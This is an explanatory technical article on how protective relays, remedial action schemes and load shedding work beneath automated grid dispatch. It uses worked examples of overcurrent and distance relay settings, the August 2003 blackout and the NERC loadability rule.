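# Protective relaying and remedial action schemes beneath automated grid dispatch

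## How a grid is controlled and which devices act on their own

An electric power grid is the network of power stations, high-voltage lines, transformers and local wires that carries electricity from producers to users. It stores very little energy, so production has to match consumption from second to second. A control centre handles the slower part of this balancing with software called an energy management system (EMS), which collects measurements, estimates the state of the grid and supports or issues dispatch instructions. Dispatch means deciding, every few minutes, how much each generator, battery or controllable load should produce or consume.

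Faults and sudden losses happen too quickly for the control centre to handle, so other equipment, most of it in substations, deals with them. A protective relay measures local current, voltage or frequency and signals a circuit breaker to open when the reading crosses a set value. Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) disconnects blocks of customers as frequency falls through set thresholds. A remedial action scheme (RAS) detects predetermined grid conditions and takes planned action, such as tripping a power station after the loss of a particular line. Engineers set all of these devices based on how they expect the control centre to run the grid. Those expectations are less likely to hold when dispatch software, conventional or learned, runs the grid closer to its limits.

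### Frequency, voltage and faults

Grid electricity is alternating current, which swings back and forth 60 times a second in North America and 50 times in Europe and Australia. This rate is its frequency, measured in hertz (Hz). NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021), a primer from the body that oversees grid reliability in North America, compares each interconnected grid to one large machine, with every generator turning in step. The machine speeds up when supply exceeds demand and slows down when supply falls short, and the frequency rises or falls with it. A device in any substation can therefore gauge the balance of the whole grid by measuring frequency locally, with no message from anywhere else.

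Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current, differs from one substation to the next and depends heavily on reactive power. Active power, measured in megawatts (MW), does useful work such as turning motors and heating rooms. Reactive power flows back and forth between the grid and the magnetic and electric fields of motors, transformers and lines, and delivers no net energy. It still uses line capacity. A line carrying 400 MW of active power and 300 units of reactive power has a total loading of 500, the square root of the sum of their squares. Reactive power is also hard to send over long, busy lines, so it has to come from nearby. A shortage lowers a region's voltage, sometimes to the point of collapse, and a surplus raises it.

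A fault is a short circuit, caused for instance by lightning flashing over an insulator or a tree touching a line. Current jumps, often to several times its normal value, and voltage near the fault drops. A circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt that current, but it needs a relay to detect the fault.

### Inertia and inverters

The rotors of conventional power stations weigh many tonnes and store kinetic energy as they spin. That stored energy is the grid's inertia. When a power station drops out, the remaining rotors slow down and give up some of it, which covers the shortfall for the first moments. The Western Interstate Energy Board (2016) stresses that this is a physical characteristic of whatever machines happen to be running, and no control action at all. Inertia sets how fast frequency begins to fall, the rate of change of frequency (RoCoF):

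RoCoF = (nominal frequency × lost power) ÷ (2 × stored kinetic energy)

According to a monthly report from ERCOT (2026), the Texas grid operator, the grid lost 1,305 MW of supply late on 17 June 2026, about 2% of its load at the time. Its machines held 301,016 megawatt-seconds of kinetic energy, which gives a calculated initial fall in frequency of 0.13 Hz per second. Frequency fell only to 59.928 Hz because generators and loads responded. If nothing had responded, it would have passed 59.7 Hz, the level at which relays disconnect some Texas customers, in a little over two seconds, or a little over one with half the inertia.

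Solar plants, batteries and most modern wind turbines instead connect through an inverter, an electronic converter that uses software to control the alternating waveform it produces. NERC notes that these inverter-based resources (IBRs) might not possess inertia in the usual sense, though they can emulate it "to varying degrees of success" through sensing and control. *Essential System Services (ESS)*, a 2025 briefing from the AEMC, the commission that writes Australia's electricity market rules, counts "grid-forming" inverters among the sources of inertia. These inverters set their own voltage waveform instead of following the grid's.

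More inverters do not always mean less inertia at a given moment. In the ten frequency events that ERCOT listed for June 2026, wind and solar supplied from 16% to 53% of load, yet stored energy stayed between about 278,000 and 311,000 megawatt-seconds. Presumably enough gas, coal and nuclear units stayed connected for the summer peaks. Inertia could be quite different on a mild, sunny spring day.

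### The layers, from milliseconds to minutes

Several layers of control respond to a disturbance, and they overlap.

| Layer | Typical speed | Where the decision happens |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay and breaker | Under a tenth of a second on most high-voltage lines | In the substation |
| Remedial action scheme | Fractions of a second to seconds | In one substation, or several linked by communications |
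| Under-frequency load shedding | Fractions of a second once frequency reaches a threshold | In the substation |
| Generator governors | Seconds | At the power station |
| Automatic generation control | New signals every few seconds, full effect over minutes | In the control centre |
| Dispatch | Every five minutes or so | In the control centre |

A governor works like the cruise control in a car. When it senses a drop in speed, it feeds the generator more power. Governors stop frequency from falling but do not bring it back to 60 Hz. Automatic generation control, which runs in the EMS, does that by sending raise and lower signals to selected plants. NERC's *Frequency Response Standard Background Document* (2012) makes the same distinction between an immediate response based on "local (device-level) control systems" and a later one from a central control system.

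In Texas, automatic responses to falling frequency start in stages. According to ERCOT's training course for market participants, *Real-Time Market Operations* (2025), generators holding reserve begin to respond at 59.983 Hz, in proportion to the drop. At 59.85 Hz, a faster reserve switches on within 15 cycles, or a quarter of a second. At 59.70 Hz, relays have 30 cycles to disconnect large customers who have sold that service. Underfrequency load shedding (UFLS) for everyone else is set at lower frequencies as a safety net. The central frequency control program runs every four seconds and the dispatch program every five minutes, so the customers' relays could finish before either program issues a new instruction.

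### One measurement and one fault

To measure the current on a 345-kilovolt line, an instrument transformer at the substation scales thousands of amperes down to a few, and a metering unit converts the result to a number. The control centre's data-gathering system polls its points in sequence, typically every two to six seconds, so readings that arrive together were taken at slightly different moments. NERC still considers them good enough for balancing.

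In the energy management system (EMS), a program called the state estimator compares thousands of readings from the grid with a model of the network and calculates the voltages and flows that best fit the readings. Contingency analysis then removes lines and power stations from the model one at a time and calculates what would overload. Li and Hedman (2019), in *Enhanced Energy Management System with Corrective Transmission Switching Strategy*, report that California's operator simulates about 2,200 such losses every five minutes. New England's contingency analysis ran every six minutes and flagged any line that would exceed 90% of its emergency limit.

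If the 345-kilovolt line is on that list, the dispatch calculation includes it as a constraint, with a shift factor for each power station. The shift factor is the share of an extra megawatt from that station that would flow over the line. The calculation also uses a load forecast, the plants' offers and their current output. PJM (2016), the operator for much of the eastern United States, described a solution that runs automatically every five minutes from data of this kind. The calculation produces a target for each plant, which travels over a data link to the company that runs the plant. By then, one reading has passed through at least four programs and two communication links.

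When lightning strikes the same line, a relay at each end detects the fault by sampling the waveform from an instrument transformer beside the breaker many times per cycle (17 milliseconds at 60 Hz). Within one or two cycles, the relay has enough samples to establish that the current, or the ratio of voltage to current, has crossed its setting, and it energises the breaker's trip coil. The breaker's contacts part, and the arc between them goes out as the current passes through zero. The line is de-energised and the fault cleared in under a tenth of a second.

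The control centre detects the trip at its next poll, seconds later, as an open breaker and zero flow on the line. The state estimator updates its model, and the next dispatch run leaves out that line. The EMS plays no part in clearing the fault, and the line would have tripped in the same few cycles if the EMS computers had been down.

### Limits, N-1 security and transfer limits

The constraints in the dispatch program come from physical limits. A thermal limit is the most current a line or transformer can carry before it overheats or, for a line, sags too low. Voltage limits keep voltages acceptable, both now and after a loss. Stability limits keep generators in step after a fault (transient stability) and ensure that swings between distant groups of generators die away (oscillatory stability). For slow swings between regions, the industry standard that ERCOT cites calls for a damping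 ratio of at least 3%. The ratios in the June 2026 events were 5% to 14%.

Operators must keep the grid within these limits even after the loss of any single element, a rule called N-1 security. *Special Protection Schemes* (2012), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, classifies grid conditions by this rule. In the normal state, the grid can withstand a predefined loss. After such a loss, it typically enters the alert state, where everything still works but a second loss could break a limit. Operators then have to restore the margin without delay, which takes minutes by redispatch. Rare combinations of failures fall outside the rule, and European operators rely on automatic defence plans for those.

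A transfer limit is the greatest flow that a set of lines can carry while still letting the grid survive a defined disturbance. Take two identical parallel lines, each able to carry 500 MW. Together they could carry 1,000 MW, but if one trips, the other must carry the whole flow, so the transfer limit is 500 MW. If each line can also tolerate 600 MW for five minutes, the limit could rise to 600 MW, provided something reliably cuts the flow to 500 MW within that time. The *Limits Advice Guidelines* (2025), which the Australian market operator AEMO wrote for network companies, require an automatic response wherever a rating lasts less than ten minutes. The extra 100 MW in this example therefore depends on a fast automatic scheme that engineers trust to work.

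Other transfer limits are unrelated to heat. For example, AEMO's *Constraint Frequently Asked Questions* describes a constraint in the Australian dispatch program that is meant to avoid voltage collapse if the line from Bendigo to Kerang, in Victoria, trips.

### Why dispatch tends to settle on a limit

Automated dispatch is an optimisation problem that minimises the total cost of generation, subject to supply equalling demand and no flow exceeding its limit. Chen's *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch (SCED) Overview* works through a small case with three generators and 540 MW of demand. Two generators, at $25 and $30 per megawatt-hour, sit at one end of a line, and the third, at $35, sits at the other. With a line limit of 600 MW, the cheapest solution sends 530 MW across the line, so the limit has no effect. When the limit is cut to 500 MW, the solution sends exactly 500 MW and the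 $35 generator makes up the difference.

The solver sets the flow at 500 MW because each megawatt moved from the $30 plant to the $35 plant adds $5 an hour. A flow of 499 MW would be slightly safer, but the objective has no term for that extra safety. The same holds for larger grids. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) describes Australia's dispatch engine as a linear-programming solver, and a linear problem of this kind has its cheapest solution at a corner of the permitted region, where limits meet. Some of those limits will be the maximum outputs of power stations rather than line limits, so a given line may have spare capacity.

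ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, groups lines into "generic transmission constraints", mostly to enforce stability and voltage limits between regions. In June 2026 it recorded congestion on 14 of these constraints, including the East Texas constraint on 22 days and the West Texas constraint on 18.

A binding limit is not in itself an emergency, because the limit already includes the N-1 margin. The optimiser adds no safety margin, so any margin must come from the people who calculated the limit. They face pressure in both directions, because AEMO reviews limits that prove too conservative and restrict trade, and also acts on flows that exceed limits. The dispatch software can also breach a limit. AEMO's *Dispatch information* explains that when constraints conflict and no solution satisfies them all, the engine violates some of them at a penalty price and returns the next-best dispatch.

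### What "independent" can mean

Engineers often call protection independent of the control centre. The word can mean four separate things, and few devices satisfy all of them.

- **Separate sensor:** the device has its own instrument transformer, or at least its own winding on a shared one, so a bad reading in the EMS does not corrupt it.
- **Separate logic:** it runs its own program on its own hardware.
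- **Separate actuator:** it has its own means of acting on the grid.
- **No need for communication:** it works from what it can measure on the spot.

A simple overcurrent relay has its own logic, needs no communication link and usually has its own sensor, but it trips the same breaker that an operator can open from the control centre. An under-frequency load-shedding (UFLS) relay is similar. A remedial action scheme that monitors a line in one place and trips a power station 200 kilometres away needs communications, and some schemes also depend on the control centre to arm them (make them ready to act) when flows are high. A problem in shared components like these can affect dispatch and protection at the same time.

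Even a relay that passes all four tests has settings based on assumptions about how people run the grid. An engineer might set a relay's pickup, the measured value at which it starts to operate, at 1,200 amperes because studies show that the line never carries more than 900. If new dispatch patterns later push 1,250 amperes through the line on a hot afternoon, the relay will trip a healthy line without any message from the control centre. It cannot detect that the studies are out of date.

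Under-frequency settings have the same weakness. If a relay takes 30 cycles to disconnect its load, frequency falls another 0.065 Hz in that time at the rate in the Texas example, or another 0.5 Hz at 1 Hz per second. Whoever chose the threshold assumed some range of inertia, but the schedule that determines which power stations run each day also determines how much inertia the grid has.

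## Overcurrent relays

An overcurrent relay orders a breaker to open when the current in a line stays too high. Manufacturers have sold these relays for more than a century. The version with a variable time delay is by far the most common protection in traditional distribution networks, the local wires that supply customers, according to *Challenges, Industry Practice, and Research Opportunities for Protection of IBR-Rich Systems*, a review from a US national laboratory (Ross, Chen and colleagues, 2024). High-voltage lines use overcurrent relays mostly as backup.

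### Choosing the pickup

An overcurrent relay distinguishes a fault from a heavy load only by the size of the current, so its pickup must be above the greatest load current and below the smallest fault current. *A Protection Method in Active Distribution Grids* (2018) uses a typical rule: the pickup must be more than twice the maximum load current and less than half the current that flows when two of the line's three phases touch. If a feeder (a line serving a district) carries at most 190 A and such a fault draws 900 A, the pickup must be between 380 and 450 A. If the fault current drops below 760 A, four times the maximum load, no pickup satisfies both limits.

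Fault current depends on the type of source supplying it. *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* (Slane and Mate, 2026) reports that conventional generators often deliver five times their rated current or more into a fault, while inverters, which limit their current to avoid overheating, may deliver twice their rated current or less.

### Instantaneous elements

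A modern relay contains several protective functions, or elements. An instantaneous element trips without deliberate delay once the current passes its setting, so it must not respond to faults on the next line. *Efficient Extreme Operating Condition Search for Online Relay Setting Calculation* (2025) gives the usual rule of setting the element at 1.2 to 1.3 times the highest current that a fault at the far end of the line could draw.

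An instantaneous overcurrent element set above the far-end fault current leaves part of the line uncovered. If a fault beside the relay draws 8,000 A and one at the far end draws 4,000 A, a setting of 5,000 A covers the first 60% of the line, and slower elements have to clear faults on the rest. If the generation schedule then changes so that fewer power stations are running and the impedance between the relay and its sources doubles, even a fault right beside the relay draws only 4,000 A. With its setting unchanged, the instantaneous element will no longer respond to a fault anywhere on the line.

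### Inverse-time curves

An inverse-time element waits before tripping, and the wait gets shorter as the current rises. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical equipment, defines a "standard inverse" curve:

t = TMS × 0.14 ÷ ((I/Is)^0.02 − 1)

Here t is the operating time in seconds, I is the measured current and Is is the pickup. TMS, the time multiplier setting, stretches or shrinks the whole curve. North American relays mostly use curves from the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, which have the general form

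t = TD × (A ÷ (M^N − 1) + B)

where M is the current as a multiple of pickup, TD is the time dial (the equivalent of TMS), and A, B and N are constants that fix the curve's shape. Guzmán, Anderson and Labuschagne (2013), in *Adaptive Inverse-Time Elements Take Microprocessor-Based Technology Beyond Emulating Electromechanical Relays*, a paper from a relay manufacturer, list the constants. With the time multiplier or time dial at 1, they give these operating times:

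| Curve | A | B | N | Time at 10 × pickup | Time at 3 × pickup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC standard inverse | 0.14 | 0 | 0.02 | 2.97 s | 6.30 s |
| IEEE moderately inverse | 0.0515 | 0.114 | 0.02 | 1.21 s | 2.43 s |
| IEEE very inverse | 19.61 | 0.491 | 2 | 0.69 s | 2.94 s |
| IEEE extremely inverse | 28.2 | 0.1217 | 2 | 0.41 s | 3.65 s |

When fault current drops, operating time increases by a larger factor on a steeper curve. The extremely inverse relay takes nine times as long to operate at three times pickup current as at ten times, while relays with the two flattest curves take only about twice as long.

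The formulas assume a steady current, but the current can change during a fault, for instance when one of several generators disconnects. In old relays, the current turned a metal disc, faster for larger currents, and the relay tripped when the disc had travelled a set distance. Digital relays imitate the disc by adding, at each processing step, the elapsed time divided by the trip time t for the present current. The relay trips when the total reaches 1. The standard now in force, IEEE (2018), includes this calculation so that relays stay coordinated when the current varies.

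### Coordination with a backup relay

Coordination means setting relays so that the one nearest the fault trips first and the next one upstream, towards the source, trips only if the first fails. The gap between their operating times has to cover the time the first breaker takes to open, plus timing errors. Engineers commonly aim for a gap of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds.

Take two relays on a feeder, both with the IEC standard inverse curve. The downstream relay has a pickup of 400 A and a TMS of 0.1. The upstream relay has a pickup of 600 A and a TMS of 0.165. A fault beyond both of them draws 4,000 A, which is 10 times the downstream pickup and 6.67 times the upstream one:

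- Downstream: 0.1 × 0.14 ÷ (10^0.02 − 1) = 0.30 s
- Upstream: 0.165 × 0.14 ÷ (6.67^0.02 − 1) = 0.60 s

The downstream relay trips first, with 0.3 seconds to spare. The same formula gives the times for weaker faults:

| Fault current | Downstream relay | Upstream relay |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 A | 0.30 s | 0.60 s |
| 1,200 A | 0.63 s | 1.65 s |
| 500 A | 3.13 s | Never trips |
| 350 A | Never trips | Never trips |

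At 1,200 A the relays still trip in the right order, but the first takes twice as long as before and the backup nearly three times as long. Faults therefore take longer to clear with a weaker source, even when every relay works as designed. Some delay is acceptable. Ross and colleagues note that distribution networks regularly tolerate fault detection times of half a second or more, and the smaller current also heats the wires less. But voltage stays low for longer, and nearby equipment has to stay connected through the dip.

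At 500 A the feeder has no backup protection, and at 350 A neither relay will ever clear the fault. Low-current faults happen on ordinary feeders too. A broken wire lying on dry soil or concrete may draw very little current, yet it can kill anyone who comes near it or start a wildfire.

Some relays lower their pickup when voltage falls, because a fault depresses voltage more than an ordinary load does. Guzmán and colleagues describe one for protecting generators, whose fault current can be lower than their full-load current. Ross and colleagues list voltage-restrained schemes among those used on microgrids (small networks that can run on their own), but warn that the schemes are hard to coordinate.

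### Generation along the feeder

In the example, all the fault current comes from the substation at the head of the feeder. A generator connected partway along the feeder can disrupt coordination in several ways.

A generator connected along a feeder can keep the upstream relay from detecting a fault, an effect called blinding. Suppose a distant fault draws 700 A from the substation, and the upstream relay would trip after about 7.5 seconds if the downstream relay failed. If a generator between the two relays, halfway to the fault in terms of impedance, adds 300 A, its current raises the voltage along the shared half of the path, so the substation supplies less. The reduction is the generator's current multiplied by the shared fraction of the impedance, or 150 A if the two currents are in phase. The upstream relay now measures 550 A, below its pickup of 600 A, and does not trip. The fault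 itself carries 850 A, so the downstream relay trips faster than before, and the loss of backup protection becomes apparent only when that relay or its breaker fails.

Extra current can also make too many relays trip. Ross and colleagues show a feeder with two reclosers, which are light-duty breakers that open for a fault and then close again in case it has cleared. Without local generation, a fault at the far end trips only the recloser closer to it, but if a generator adds to the fault current, the upstream recloser can also trip and cut off customers who could have stayed connected.

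A third problem is that a plain overcurrent relay does not detect the direction of a fault. When there are sources at both ends of a line, a fault just behind the relay can draw nearly the same current through it as a fault just ahead. The relay would trip for either, and tripping for the fault behind it disconnects a healthy line. A directional element prevents this by comparing the phase angle of the current with that of a voltage to determine which way the fault current is flowing. Engineers then set the relay to trip for one direction only. Most modern relays that offer inverse-time curves also offer this element. A fault very close to the relay can pull the comparison voltage almost to zero, so manufacturers add further logic for such cases.

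Modest levels of local generation apparently don't often break coordination in practice. Ross and colleagues say trouble typically begins only when the penetration of local generation is very high, around 100%. They also cite 2023 tests in which Southern California Edison and the consultancy Quanta Technology found no miscoordination until inverter capacity on the feeder reached 150% of peak load. However, that feeder was small and simple, and the testers tried few faults. Engineers still have to check each feeder, which makes every protection study longer.

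### Reconfiguration

Distribution networks often have spare switches that normally stay open. After a fault, or to reduce losses, an operator can close one of them and open a different switch so that a stretch of line receives power from another substation. Utilities are fitting more of these switches with motors and remote control.

Reconfiguration can reverse the order of the relays. If power in the worked example arrives from the other end, the 600 A relay is nearer the fault and the 400 A relay becomes its backup. For a 4,000 A fault, the backup still trips in 0.30 seconds, before the 600 A relay that should have cleared the fault, and customers between the two relays lose supply unnecessarily.

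Sandia National Laboratories reproduced this kind of failure with physical relays connected to a simulated network. *Adaptive Protection and Control for High Penetration PV and Grid Resilience* (Reno, Jimenez-Aparicio and colleagues, 2024) describes the test. The team changed the network's layout without changing the relay settings, then applied a fault. The wrong relay tripped first and blacked out a section that could have stayed on.

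Software that picks the layout may not take the order of the relays into account. *LLM4DistReconfig* (2025) fine-tunes a large language model to choose switch positions that minimise resistive losses, while keeping lines within their limits and the network connected and free of loops. A layout can meet all of those conditions and still put the relays in the wrong order. Conventional optimisers with the same objective can also produce such layouts. A faster optimiser that changes the layout more often gives engineers less time to check the relay settings.

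### Settings that follow the grid

Engineers can keep overcurrent relays coordinated by changing their settings when the grid changes. Digital relays can usually store up to six setting groups, each a complete set of pickups, time multipliers and other values, and programmable logic selects the active one. Guzmán and colleagues describe a substation with two transformers in parallel. When one is out of service, the fault current divides differently and the relays lose their coordination, so engineers prepare a separate group for that condition.

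Sandia's system goes further and calculates new settings as conditions change. It collects breaker positions and generator outputs, updates a model of the network, simulates faults throughout it and searches for the settings that let the relays clear those faults fastest while still tripping in the correct order. It then sends the new settings to the relays. When the team repeated the failed test with this system running, the correct relay tripped and the customers stayed connected.

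The team also examined what would happen if the communication link failed. It trained a forecasting model on settings calculated for most of a simulated year, then had each relay predict its own settings for the remaining 936 hours from local measurements. Across 3,340 checks of the time gap between a relay and its backup, fixed settings put the relays in the wrong order 254 times, the predicted settings 19 times and the full optimiser never. However, the predicted settings produced the right order with a gap under 0.25 seconds in 504 checks, compared with 365 for the fixed settings.

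Network companies hope that adaptive settings will also free up capacity. UK Power Networks' *Constellation Project Progress Report* (2025) describes load blinding, a function that stops a relay from tripping on heavy power flow by checking the power factor, the share of the flow that is active power. The company estimates that a single fixed setting would leave 1.4 gigavolt-amperes of spare capacity in Great Britain unusable by 2050, and is testing software that adjusts the setting to the flows. However, after laboratory tests it concluded that a fully adaptive system may not be effective in the foreseeable future unless the network changes substantially. At the live sites, it had not fixed a communication fault between the software and one of the protection units by the end of 2025.

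Setting groups also make it possible for a healthy, correctly programmed relay to be in the wrong group for the present network layout. Suppose the downstream relay in the worked example has a second group with a pickup of 800 A, intended for a layout in which it carries more load. If that group stays active after the network returns to normal, the relay takes 1.72 seconds to clear a 1,200 A fault, so the upstream relay, which takes 1.65 seconds, trips first. At currents between 600 and 800 A, only the upstream relay trips.

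Relays sometimes end up in the wrong settings group. A safety notice from the EEA (2025), New Zealand's Electricity Engineers' Association, describes a relay that stayed in group 4, which the company used for commissioning tests. The worker doing the switching had not understood the effect of selecting that group, and the selection raised no alarm in the control room. The notice also warns that pressing the wrong button on a relay's front panel can trip equipment unexpectedly. Software can also put a relay in the wrong group. The manual for GE's *T60 Transformer Protection System* explains that group 1 becomes active whenever no other group is, and advises a firmware upgrade for relays that wrongly switch to group 1 after losing power.

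Switching a relay to another settings group carries some risk even when the change is correct. According to Guzmán and colleagues, a relay disables all its protection for several cycles while it changes groups, and its inverse-time elements restart from zero. A fault during the change therefore takes longer to clear. Their design avoids the switch by continuously recalculating the curve within one group.

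Ross and colleagues doubt that adaptive protection will spread beyond special projects. Engineers have to study every operating condition the scheme might encounter, and the number of conditions grows exponentially with the size of the network. Ten switches that can each be open or closed give 1,024 combinations, far more than six groups can cover, even though many would not be usable layouts. Settings can be calculated automatically to avoid that limit, but engineers then have to show that the relay will remain safe with settings nobody has tested. A battery project on Cape Cod made adaptive logic work for about 11,000 customers, but its designers had reliable information about a single large battery plant. They would rarely have such information about an ordinary feeder with hundreds of customer-owned solar systems.

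Their other objection is that much of the research uses fast communication links to send relays new curves, when the same links could carry a blocking signal. A relay that detects a fault sends this signal to make the relay upstream wait. Utilities already use this method, and it depends much less on having exactly the right curve for each layout.

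## Distance relays on heavily loaded lines

High-voltage lines mostly rely on distance relays, which compare current with voltage, because an overcurrent relay covers less of its line when fewer power stations are running. FERC (2020), the US energy regulator, calls distance relays impedance relays and describes them as the most common relays on transmission lines. Their weakness is that heavy load at low voltage can produce the same readings as a distant fault. In August 2003, relays that tripped on load helped spread a local failure in Ohio across much of northeastern North America.

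### Measuring distance in ohms

Impedance, measured in ohms, is voltage divided by current in an alternating-current circuit. Each kilometre of a line adds roughly the same impedance, so the impedance between a relay and a short circuit indicates how far away the short circuit is. Suppose a 345-kilovolt line has 40 ohms of impedance from end to end, and a fault joins all three phases halfway along. With many power stations running, the relay might measure 120,000 volts between each phase and earth and a current of 6,000 A, which gives 20 ohms. With few running, it might measure 60,000 volts and 3,000 A, which also gives 20 ohms.

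Impedance also has an angle, which is how far the current lags behind the voltage. The impedance of a high-voltage line is mostly reactance, the part that comes from magnetic fields, so fault current lags by perhaps 75 to 85 degrees. Customers mostly draw active power, so load current usually lags by less than 30 degrees. Engineers plot impedance with resistance on the horizontal axis and reactance on the vertical axis. Faults fall near a steep line from the origin, and normal load lies far out to the right.

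The classic tripping zone on this chart is a circle through the origin, called a mho characteristic ("ohm" backwards). The relay operates when the measured impedance falls inside the circle. The diameter is the relay's set reach, and engineers tilt it to roughly the angle of the line. At any other angle the reach is shorter:

reach at angle θ = set reach × cos(maximum torque angle − θ)

The tilt of the diameter is called the maximum torque angle, a name left over from relays with moving parts. Modern relays add further conditions, including a minimum current and a directional check, according to *Line protection considerations for systems with inverter-based resources* (Chowdhury, 2024), a presentation from a relay manufacturer.

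A distance relay usually has three zones. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 blackout, describes them roughly as follows. The last column applies typical settings to the 40-ohm line.

| Zone | Reach | Delay | On the 40-ohm line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 80% of the line | None | 32 ohms |
| 2 | The whole line and a little beyond | A few tenths of a second | 50 ohms |
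| 3 | Well beyond the line | 1 to 2 seconds | 100 ohms |

Zone 1 trips without delay, so it stops short of the far end of the line. Otherwise, a small measuring error could trip the line for a fault on the next one. Zone 2 covers the rest of the line and trips after a delay, which gives the next line's relays time to clear their own faults. Zone 3 is a backup in case a relay or breaker at the next substation fails. It needs a long reach partly because other lines feed current into the same fault, which raises the voltage at the relay and makes the fault appear farther away than it is.

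### When load looks like a fault

At normal voltage, a 345-kilovolt line carrying 1,000 A has an apparent impedance of 199 ohms, well outside all three circles. The impedance falls when current rises, for instance because a parallel line has tripped. It also falls when voltage drops. If customers keep drawing the same power, current rises as voltage drops, so a 15% drop in voltage cuts the apparent impedance by 28%. Low voltage also tends to come with heavy reactive flow, which increases the impedance angle and moves the load towards the wider part of the circle.

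Suppose the 100-ohm zone 3 element has a maximum torque angle of 75 degrees. Load at 30 degrees is 45 degrees from the maximum torque angle, so the reach at the load angle is 100 × cos 45°, or 70.7 ohms. At 85% of nominal voltage, each phase is at 0.85 × 345,000 ÷ √3, or about 169,300 volts. Dividing by 70.7 ohms gives 2,394 A. If the load stays above that current for the full zone 3 delay, the relay trips a healthy line.

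The same calculation at other angles shows how much the reactive flow matters:

| Load angle | Reach | Trips at, normal voltage | Trips at, 85% voltage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 42.3 ohms | 4,713 A | 4,006 A |
| 30° | 70.7 ohms | 2,817 A | 2,394 A |
| 45° | 86.6 ohms | 2,300 A | 1,955 A |

Zone 2, with half the reach, needs twice the current, so load is mainly a problem for zone 3.

### The blackout of August 2003

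On 14 August 2003, three 345-kilovolt lines near Cleveland sagged into trees and tripped between 15:05 and 15:41. These were real faults, and the relays cleared them correctly. The power shifted to the underlying 138-kilovolt lines, which overloaded, sagged and tripped. The control-room alarms at FirstEnergy, the local utility, had failed, and its operators began to recognise the danger only at about 15:42. They did not disconnect any customers to relieve the lines.

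At 16:05:55 the 138-kilovolt Dale–West Canton line sagged into a tree after carrying up to 180% of its normal rating. Its power moved to the 345-kilovolt Sammis–Star line, loading it above 120% of its rating. Two seconds later a zone 3 relay tripped that line. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, there was no fault and no major power swing at that moment. Voltage at Star was 90.8% of nominal, and reactive flow on the line was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day.

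A rough check using the investigators' figures suggests that the relay in the worked example would have tripped too. FirstEnergy rated the line at 1,310 megavolt-amperes (MVA, a measure of active and reactive loading combined), or about 2,190 A. At 120% of that current and 90.8% of nominal voltage, the apparent impedance is about 69 ohms, which is less than the relay's reach of 70.7 ohms at a load angle of 30 degrees.

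In the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays or on zone 2 relays set to do the same job. Several of the zone 2 relays in Michigan reached past the end of the line by more than 200% and had no added delay for backup. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units had shut down and tens of millions of people had no electricity.

All of these relays operated according to their settings. The Task Force concluded that they greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout but did not cause it. It argued that without those trips, each overloaded line might have stayed in service for as long as 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, which could have left time to disconnect load. The overloaded Dale–West Canton line had lasted 20 minutes. The physics seems sound, but FirstEnergy's operators had already let an hour go by, so it is hard to know how well they would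 have used another half hour. The investigators were more definite that disconnecting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star trip could have averted the blackout. FirstEnergy had no automatic scheme to do this.

### The loadability rule

Relay loadability is the greatest normal or emergency load that a line can carry before its relay responds as if to a fault. After the blackout, NERC wrote a mandatory loadability standard, PRC-023, and FERC approved the first version in 2010. The version in use in July 2026 was PRC-023-6, according to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026).

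The most widely used test in the standard takes the line's highest seasonal rating, for whichever permitted duration is closest to four hours. The relay must not operate at or below 150% of that current, at 85% of nominal voltage and a load angle of 30 degrees. Under those conditions, the 100-ohm relay trips at 2,394 A:

- With a rating of 1,500 A, the relay has to tolerate 2,250 A, so it passes.
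- With a rating of 1,800 A, it has to tolerate 2,700 A, so it fails.

The highest rating that this relay can support is just under 1,600 A.

NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings V1.1* (2024) explains that the 150% approximates the current a line can carry for 15 minutes, with some margin for errors in the relay and its instrument transformers. A company that has worked out a 15-minute rating may use 115% of that rating instead. The 1,800 A line would then pass if its 15-minute rating were below about 2,080 A.

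Engineers can also change the shape or tilt of the zone. If they turn the maximum torque angle from 75 to 90 degrees and increase the diameter to 103.5 ohms, the relay still reaches 100 ohms along a line whose impedance angle is 75 degrees. At the load angle, the reach falls from 70.7 to 51.8 ohms and the trip current rises to about 3,270 A, so the setting passes at the 1,800 A rating. But the relay then covers fewer faults with extra resistance, such as an arc through a tree. Many digital relays can instead exclude a wedge of the zone around the usual load angles, a function called load encroachment.

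On a very long line, even zone 2 can restrict the load. If the protected line had an impedance of 80 ohms, a zone 2 reach of 125% would be 100 ohms, with the same trip current of 2,394 A. NERC allows such a setting, on the grounds that relays set this way did not cause any of the documented cascades under steady conditions. The line's load is then limited to about 2,080 A, so that the trip current is 15% above the limit. The dispatch program has to keep the load within that limit even if the conductor could carry more.

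The rule would probably have kept Sammis–Star in service at 16:05:57. FirstEnergy's neighbours and the regional coordinators used a lower emergency rating for the line than FirstEnergy did, 1,076 MVA, or about 1,800 A. Under the present test, a relay based on that rating could reach no more than 62.7 ohms at 30 degrees, and one based on FirstEnergy's own rating no more than 51.5. The load, at about 69 ohms, would have been outside both limits unless its angle was much larger than 30 degrees. But the test depends on an accurate rating, and the Task Force never established why the companies had different ratings for the same line.

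### Ratings that change by the hour

Utilities traditionally gave a line one rating per season, based on conservative weather assumptions. Cold air and wind cool the conductor, so the line can often carry more than its seasonal rating allows. FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings* defines an ambient-adjusted rating as one that applies for no more than an hour and reflects an up-to-date forecast of air temperature. According to FERC (2024), the rating must change with every five-degree Fahrenheit change in temperature. The American Public Power Association reports that PJM now dispatches on hourly ratings for 47 weather regions.

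Dynamic line ratings also account for wind and other weather along the line. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, says that these ratings are typically higher than those based on conservative assumptions, but that they are very sensitive to wind speed and need continuous monitoring.

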